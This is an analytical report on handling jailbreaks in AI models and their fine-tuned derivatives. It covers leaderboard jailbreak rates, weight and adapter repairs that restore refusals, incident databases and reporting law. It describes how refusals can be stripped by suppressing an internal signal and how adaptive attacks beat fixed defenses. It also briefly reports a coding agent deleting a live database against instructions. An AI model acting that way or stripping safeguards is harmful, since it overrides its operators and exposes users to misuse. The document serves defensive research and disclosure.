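Google has argued that problems like jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this reply, at least for known methods and 2024 models. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that Google and OpenAI both made changes after it reported problems with their models, but that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

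The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A developer that already has good filters, people to update them and a way to test the result can block a new jailbreak in days or weeks. Setting this up takes much longer, but once it is in place, the developer can use examples from each new report to make a quick fix.

### What deployed defenses achieve

The best evidence on how well developers' defenses work comes from FAR.AI's tests in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives,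 or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These differences are far too large to be noise, and they suggest that the weaker models' developers could do much better with existing methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defense. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including filters on prompts and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They think the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on such layers. This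 is plausible, but the tests measured only whether each attack got through, so they can't show which layer stopped the ones that failed.

The two strongest models may have had universal jailbreaks despite the zeros, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave knew of one for GPT-5.6 Sol. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to 0.3 percent of the whole collection could still work, or about 300,000 out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to work better against strong defenses.

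The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human judgments of 600 responses and found that the scoring missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. But neither the scoring nor the human reviewers established that the dangerous answers were correct. The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

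The biggest limitation for derivatives is that FAR.AI tested only hosted models, whose filters and monitors don't come with a downloaded copy. F5 Labs (2026) included open-weight models in its security ranking for July 2026, where scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, so an open-weight model isn't necessarily the least secure available. But one can't infer much from its score about a product whose operator has added a filter or removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning.

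### Carrying a repair over to a fine-tune

It would save a great deal of work if the base model's developer could publish a small repair that every fine-tuner could apply. Suppose the original model has parameters θ and the repaired one has parameters θ′. A fine-tuner whose model has parameters φ could try

φ′ = φ + α(θ′ − θ),

where α sets the strength of the repair. If the fine-tuning and the repair changed mostly different things, the new model should keep its specialist knowledge and gain the fix.

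Researchers have tested methods similar to this one, mainly to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. They usually start from the difference between a model with safety training and one without it. *EnchTable* (2025), for example, obtains the difference by training a model of the same design on harmful data, then merges the lost safety behavior back into fine-tuned models. These experiments are encouraging, but restoring refusals in general is a different task from fixing one reported jailbreak that also worked on the original model.

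In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on the same fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned four chat models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on harmless data from up to five subjects. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. The table gives the average refusal rate over seven tests for four of these models.

| Fine-tune | Original model | After fine-tuning | Weight difference added | Fine-tuning repeated with safeguards | Extra training against harmful answers |
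|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Adding a weight difference took seconds and helped in every case, but it didn't fully restore the original refusal rate where fine-tuning had done the most damage. Repeating the fine-tuning worked better, but took hours and required the original training data. Each figure comes from a single run. A higher refusal rate also isn't always an improvement, since a model that refuses everything would score 100 percent.

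The strength of the repair matters a lot. In another experiment, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on a test of harmful requests from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A carefully adjusted repair raised the rate to 72.0 percent in about four seconds, and the model's score on medical exam questions rose slightly, from 50.6 to 53.1 percent. But after a different repair at full strength, the model refused only 13.5 percent of harmful requests and answered only 20.7 percent of the exam questions correctly. A fine-tuner who applied that repair without testing it would have made the model less safe and much worse at answering medical questions.

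### One repair for many fine-tunes

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, made one safety adapter for each of five models and reused it on four fine-tunes of that model. For each fine-tune, they used a few examples to adjust only the adapter's strength at different layers. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from about 32 percent to 40 percent, and the adapter lowered it to about 28 percent. Accuracy on the fine-tunes' own tasks hardly changed. The benefit was 3 to 8 percentage points for the fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B and about 17 to 26 points for those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The repair carried over to the fine-tunes, but maintainers should not record a model as fixed when about 28 percent of attacks still succeed.

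Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, doubt that one fixed weight difference can repair every fine-tune. They trained pairs of adapters in eight professional fields, one with safety data and one without, and found that the change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated to the one that made a legal adapter safe. They therefore trained a small network for each base model to compute a separate correction for each adapter. These corrections reduced the average attack success rate from about 70 to 13 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters they downloaded from a public site.

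The two results are compatible. Arazzi and colleagues started from models that had never learned to refuse, while Wang and colleagues started from chat models that had. A shared repair may be enough to strengthen refusals that partly remain, but not to create them in a new field. The network also did fairly well in fields that Arazzi and colleagues left out of its training, with the attack success rate rising by 0.7 to 6.7 points on one measure. Such repairs can badly affect ability, however. A more aggressive version of the network lost 23 points of accuracy on average, largely because it refused harmless questions.

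The closest thing to an ordinary software patch is a short prefix that the vendor sends to its customers. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prefix of 50 artificial "words", which are lists of numbers learned through training. The customer's software places them before every prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the prefix increased the parameter count by 0.003 percent and reduced toxicity by 69 percent. An adapter about 200 times larger reduced it by 73 percent.

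Unlike software patches, these prefixes don't combine well. Arif and colleagues trained one against toxic language, and when they trained it further against gender bias, the share of test prompts that produced toxic text rose from 43 to 58 percent. When they instead averaged two separate prefixes, the share returned to 100 percent, the same as with no patch. A vendor that fixed one flaw a month would have to retest every earlier fix each time. The researchers also trained each prefix for a particular model, so a fine-tuner can't assume that the base model's prefix will work on the fine-tuned model.

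### How easily people can undo a repair

Anyone with a repaired model's weights can probably undo the repair. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying into a fine-tune the part of the base model's weights that most directly produces refusals. The idea comes from Arditi and colleagues, who removed the same part to create a permanent jailbreak. In a small demonstration by Seth and colleagues, a Qwen model refused all four harmful requests before they suppressed the corresponding internal signal, and none afterward. A repair that relies on a prefix is even easier to undo, because the user can leave the prefix out.

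Owners can also undo a repair by accident. Seth and colleagues cite research in which light fine-tuning brought back dangerous abilities that earlier training had suppressed. They did not test whether their own repairs survive another round of fine-tuning. Owners should therefore retest a repair each time they update the model.

These methods suit owners who want a safe model and have accidentally lost its refusals, but they don't stop someone who wants an unsafe one. Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that the correction works against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it. A fine-tuner who still has the original data will usually do best to retrain from the repaired base with safety examples added. If the data is gone, they can try repairing the weights. In either case, they should put a filter in front of the model while they work.

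### What model hosts can do

Websites such as Hugging Face control the pages where new users find models, though they can't repair copies already downloaded. The mildest step they can take is to post a warning. A useful warning names the affected files and the fixed version, and appears on the pages of both the original model and its declared derivatives. The site could also send the warning through its software, so that a program loading the flawed version displays it to operators who never revisit the page.

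Gating a model means making people request access or accept conditions before they download it. On Hugging Face, users of a gated model share their username and email address with its publisher. Gating a model after someone finds a flaw mainly slows new downloads. A publisher that gated the model from the start also has a list of people to warn, though the list won't include anyone who got the model from somebody else.

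Removing a model from its hosting site is the strongest step, but it can backfire. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist message board, but copies remained available elsewhere. Removing a popular base model could also break harmless products that load it by name and lead their operators to use unofficial copies that carry no warnings. If the site also deletes the model's page, existing users lose the place where they might have learned about the flaw.

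As a compromise, hosts could treat flawed models the way PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, treats faulty releases. A maintainer there can "yank" a version, and installation tools then skip it unless someone asks for that exact version. The model's page would stay online with an explanation. This would be a sensible default for most jailbreaks. Hosts should completely block downloads of files that run malicious code and models built specifically to help with serious crimes.

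### What "fixed" should mean

A developer can block a reported prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. The underlying methods often still worked. Similarly, *aiXamine* (2026) found that some models resisted fixed attacks much better than an adaptive one that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 for resistance to two sets of known attacks, but only 38 against the adaptive one. Gemini 3 scored about 95, 96 and 20. The gap isn't inevitable, since Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three.

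A fix can also stop a method from working in one subject but not in others. FAR.AI's tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the tester found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more. If someone had reported one of those jailbreaks with only a biological example, retesting that example could have made the whole problem look solved.

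To check a fix, the maintainer of a public record should first rerun the reported jailbreak on the old version. If it no longer works there, the test has a mistake or the service has changed, so the jailbreak's failure on the new version doesn't show that the fix works. On the new version, the maintainer should then try the reported prompts, variants that the developer hasn't seen, and the same method on other dangerous subjects. For a severe flaw, an experienced tester should also spend some time trying to get around the fix.

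The test should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by making the model refuse too much. The maintainer should compare refusals and ordinary performance before and after the fix, using tasks from the product's own field. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, a repaired loan-assessment model refused 93.5 percent of generally harmful requests, slightly more than before its fine-tuning. But it refused only 4.2 percent of prompts that tried to make it break fair-lending rules, so a general safety test would have missed the problem most important to a bank.

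The status should apply to a particular version and include how it was fixed. Suppose the developer of the fictional Heron 2 retrains it not to write fraudulent emails and releases the result as Heron 2.1. The maintainer keeps the earlier rule that a model counts as affected if the jailbreak works at least 1 percent of the time.

| Item | What happened | Affected status |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | The old weights are still available | Affected, with a link to 2.1 |
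| Heron 2.1 | No successes in 299 attempts, including new variants | Fixed, at the 1 percent threshold |
| Heron-Law 1.0 | Its owner has changed nothing | Affected |
| Heron-Law 1.1 | Its owner applied a weight repair, but nobody has tested it | Under investigation |
| Wren 1.0 | It is a distilled student, so retraining Heron 2 didn't change it | Affected |
| DeskHelp | Its filter blocks the reported prompts, but 9 of 100 new variants worked | Affected again |

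DeskHelp was marked "fixed" after its first retest, in which none of 299 attempts got past the filter. That result was accurate for the prompts tested, so the maintainer should keep it with its date and add the new one. Customers can then see when the filter worked and what got past it later. The experiments on weight repairs suggest that Heron-Law's owner should wait for a separate test of version 1.1 rather than claim the developer's result, even though the repair came from Heron 2.1.

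## Recording flaws and incidents so that others can use them

Suppose a criminal uses the Heron 2 jailbreak to make DeskHelp write emails that cheat a small company out of $40,000, and a newspaper reports the fraud. The owner of Heron-Law 1.0, which has the same flaw, would want to know. But the article names only DeskHelp, so a search for "Heron" finds nothing. The flaw record lists both products but doesn't show that anyone has lost money, so the owner may decide to delay the repair until next year.

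The owner needs a link between the two records. An incident record describes one event, while a flaw record describes a weakness that may exist in many products and may never have hurt anyone. One flaw can contribute to dozens of incidents, and one incident can involve several flaws, so each record should have its own number and list the numbers of related records. The owner could then follow the numbers from the record of the fraud to the record of the flaw, and from there to the entry for Heron-Law.

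### Why a catalog should separate weaknesses from harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents. In one incident, from July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Another record covers EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The registry lists the Replit incident as real harm and EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody has documented EchoLeak harming a customer.

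| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside research | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38 percent of the records involve real harm, but this figure mostly reflects how many records of each kind the researchers happened to find, and it also depends on who publishes them. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24 percent involve real harm. The share rose to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records.

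The registry can link a record to a CVE identifier, and it gives a later attack its own record if the attack has a separate source and raises a new question about harm. These features are close to what the owner of a derivative model needs, but the registry excludes ordinary text-only jailbreaks, so Mindgard's jailbreak of the Kimi models would probably not qualify.

### The three main incident databases

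Three public databases cover AI incidents more generally. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers and human editors. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project that also selects its entries by hand. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort the news.

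| Database | Size in 2026 | Sources | What counts as one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Numbers up to 1618 by the end of July | Mostly news articles that people submit | One event or connected episode |
| AIAAIC | Probably over 1,000 incidents that AIID lacks | Public sources | An incident or a controversy |
| AIM | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September | News articles collected automatically | A group of articles about the same event |

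AIID has grown quickly. It had more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. Its editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026 alone (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). A small group does much of the collecting. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people made 4,932 and an unknown number of anonymous contributors made the rest.

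AIID's editors distinguish incidents from "issues", which are possible harms that haven't yet happened or that nobody has detected. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) generally treats a vulnerability report as an issue until someone exploits the vulnerability and causes harm. An attempted attack can also count as an incident if it is a near harm, meaning that it came close to harming a real target and something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, a bank employee might stop a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. An attack usually isn't a near harm if the AI system's own safeguard stopped it.

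An AIID entry has fields for the developer, the deployer, whoever was harmed, and the systems involved. Editors can name a model in the last field, but the guide describes no separate field for its version or base model. It warns researchers that a product may change completely over several years while keeping its name. It also tells editors not to guess the developer from the style of an output or a company's popularity. That is good practice, but when a journalist doesn't know which model a product uses, the database will lack that information too.

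AIM works on a much larger scale, examining about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The software then labels each article separately and uses the most common label. Another model uses three articles to write a summary and assign tags such as the country, the industry and the type of harm. The OECD's description doesn't mention a tag for the model's version or parent.

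The databases also differ in what they count as a separate event. The OECD's AIM has a December 2026 entry for New Mexico's lawsuit alleging that xAI's Grok generated sexual images of children. AIID's editors would normally attach a lawsuit to the incident that led to it. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who adds up entries from both databases could easily count the same harm twice.

### What the databases miss and what they count twice

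Before an incident reaches a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI contributed to it, and tell a person who will publicize it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these requirements favor sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and have the means to complain. A chatbot's shocking answer may be in the news the same day, while a credit-scoring model that quietly disadvantages people in a few neighborhoods may never be reported. A flaw that makes a law firm's fine-tuned model slightly too willing to help with fraud is more like the credit-scoring case.

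Coverage may also be getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists report a smaller share of AI failures as AI becomes routine, although public interest in AI pushes the number of reports up. OECD researchers found that reported incidents were increasing but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events (*AI incidents analysis and trends*, 2026). This result can't distinguish a change in how often AI causes harm from a change in what journalists cover.

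Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three databases. After they removed AIM entries that described no actual harm and merged duplicates, 9,001 incidents since 2016 remained. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were in AIM alone. Some of this difference reflects AIM's broader coverage, but some may be duplicates, because the researchers set their software to keep records separate when a match was uncertain.

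Duplicates are common even in smaller collections. Kumar and colleagues found that 115 of their 602 initial candidates, or 19 percent, repeated others. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article may create a second entry. AIID has to match each new report to the right incident among more than a thousand, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to suggest likely matches.

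Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries summarized harm to many people. Three others described safety tests. The sixfold increase in entries is therefore almost no guide to how many people chatbots had harmed.

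Even careful readers can disagree about whether an incident meets a written definition. When several people made these judgments, their agreement was only moderate for injuries involving self-driving vehicles (an average of 0.56) and somewhat better for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm (0.68), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For derivatives, the biggest gap in incident records is the identity of the AI system's maker. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classified as malicious use, 1,706 (45 percent) had no source naming the organization that had provided or deployed the AI. Companies rarely fill such gaps themselves. They had reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings with US securities regulators.

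### Looking up the derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a useful test case because many people have built on it and researchers have found flaws in several of its derivatives. The databases' rules indicate which cases could qualify for an entry. The first two cases in the table come from research, and the last two are invented.

| Case | AIID | AIM | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
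| Fine-tuning on legal data makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests | An issue at most | A hazard at most, and only with press coverage | Probably left out |
| A distilled student picks up its teacher's habit of deleting files | An issue at most | A hazard at most, and only with press coverage | Possible, as a research demonstration |
| A firm's fine-tune invents rulings, and a lawyer cites them in court | An incident | An incident, with press coverage | Only if agent features played a part |
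| Attackers persuade a support assistant to hand over customers' accounts | An incident | An incident, with press coverage | Included |

AIAAIC's form accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, according to Longpre and colleagues, so someone could submit any of the four there.

Even if every eligible case had an entry, a search for "Llama 3.1 8B" could miss the two invented incidents. An article about the court case would probably name the law firm but might not identify the model. AIID's editors would then enter a general category, such as AI-assisted legal drafting systems. The base_model tags on Hugging Face could provide the names of declared derivatives to search for, but not of most products that contain them. An owner would have to search for hundreds of names and still miss any incident in which nobody had identified the model.

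Even a thorough search of these records therefore can't find every known flaw or incident involving the model's derivatives. An empty result is particularly easy to misread, because it could mean that nothing has gone wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, that the case was only an issue, or that the article used a product's name instead of the model's.

AIID's editors can already record relationships between entities, including models and products. If they recorded that a legal assistant runs on a particular fine-tune, and that the fine-tune descends from Llama 3.1 8B, a search for the base model could lead to the court case. They would need good evidence for each relationship, which they could request from the product's operator. If they ask and still can't identify the base model, they should record "base model unknown" so that users know someone tried to find out.

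### What companies have to report by law

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases built from news articles are limited to what people publish or volunteer. Regulators can ask for more. In the US, for example, companies have to report automated-vehicle crashes that meet set conditions, so Mengesha and colleagues could take totals directly from the government's data instead of estimating them from news stories. They counted 537 matching incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, though the data still contain some duplicates.

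Laws on AI models are less helpful to outsiders. The main duties in Europe and California are as follows.

| Rule | Who must report | What | How fast | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or sooner for the worst cases | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | No general duty to publish |
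| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours | Affected users must hear, but reports are not automatically public |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only anonymized summaries |

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers have 10 days to report a death and two days to report an infrastructure disruption. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can be the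 provider of that tool, so the rules cover makers of wrappers and fine-tunes if their product is high-risk, which a general writing assistant usually isn't.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duty to report incidents has little practical effect until those rules apply.

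Providers of general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk have a separate duty to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for its signatories: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta declined. The code also asks developers to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to them, which could help a developer learn that a derivative has caused harm.

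Most people who fine-tune models have no such duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A law firm's fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of that. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that reports about high-risk systems and general-purpose models go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. So even if a developer reports an incident promptly, the law firm may never hear about it.

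The Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to tracing flaws, but it defines a vulnerability more narrowly. Its reporting duty applies from September 11, 2026. A manufacturer has to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A prompt injection that steals a customer's email could qualify, but a user who gets weapons advice from their own chatbot probably hasn't exploited a system without its owner's permission.

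A commercial app that contains a model can come under the Act, whether the model is original or derived. A hobbyist who shares a free model outside any business generally doesn't, and a service that runs entirely on a website may fall under other rules. From December 2027, manufacturers must also report a vulnerability in a component to whoever maintains it. If a model counts as a component, the app's maker would have to notify the model's developer. The maker wouldn't have to notify other companies that use the same model, a step that a coordinator would add.

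SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Most makers of fine-tunes don't work at that scale, and the law doesn't cover wrappers as such. But the law adds the computing used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training, so it could arguably apply to someone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model.

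By August 2026, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had also enacted similar laws for large developers, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. New York's reporting duty starts in 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

Moonshot would probably not have had to report Mindgard's jailbreak under any of the European or Californian rules, because a test that harms nobody is neither a serious incident nor an exploited vulnerability. The rules mostly cover harm, and the officials who receive the reports don't have to publish them. People who want to know about a flaw before it causes harm still depend on voluntary disclosure. Regulators could help without revealing companies' secrets if, for each confirmed incident, they published the affected model and version,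 the general kind of flaw and a flaw identifier.

### Measuring whether disclosure works

A coordinator should publish results as well as records, because a database can grow every year while the flaws in it remain unfixed. Four figures would give the owner of a derived model most of the information they need.

| Figure | What to measure | What is available in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Days from the first harm to the first report | A rough estimate from news-based databases |
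| Traced derivatives resolved | Share that someone has fixed, withdrawn or tested and found unaffected | No general figure |
| Time to fix | Days from the developer's notice to a tested fix | A few individual cases |
| Recurrence | Share of fixed flaws that work again in the next model | Repeated safety tests, but few results for particular flaws |

Time to notice is the easiest to estimate. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database gave for the incident, the median gap was 117 days. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and at least 485 days for another quarter. It doesn't show when the developer found out, which could be much earlier or later. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes that reports sometimes take months to appear in databases, which can add further delay. A flaw also exists before it causes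 harm, so a coordinator should separately measure the time from a model's release to the first flaw report.

A coordinator can raise the share of derivatives resolved by finding fewer of them. One who finds 10 derivatives and resolves nine scores 90 percent, while one who finds all 146 declared descendants of Granite 3.1 and resolves 73 scores 50 percent, despite resolving eight times as many. Coordinators should therefore publish how many derivatives they found, how many they resolved, and how they searched. A model still under investigation shouldn't count as resolved. Reporting how many people use the unresolved models would also help, because one popular product can matter more than a hundred abandoned uploads.

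Time to fix is misleading if it counts only the flaws that have been fixed. Suppose a developer receives ten reports, fixes four of the flaws in 10 days each, and still has six open after 100 days. The median for the fixed flaws is 10 days, but the median for all ten will be more than 100 days because six have already lasted that long. Coordinators should include open cases and report hosted models separately from open-weight ones. For open-weight models, they should also measure how long owners take to install the fix.

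To check whether an old flaw has returned, a tester has to run the same attacks on each new model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests, does this with private test prompts. By December 2026 it had measured how well 54 models resisted attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Attempts at chemical misuse succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These scores help compare a model with its predecessor, but each combines many attacks, so a score can improve even if an old jailbreak starts working again.

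Barton-Cooper's tests come closer to measuring recurrence because he used one jailbreak on several generations of models. It worked much less often on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot hadn't eliminated the problem. Developers could measure recurrence routinely by rerunning the prompts from closed cases before each release, much as Cattell and colleagues propose. If 6 of 40 fixed jailbreaks worked again, the developer could reopen those records and warn the owners of derived models before they moved to the new model.
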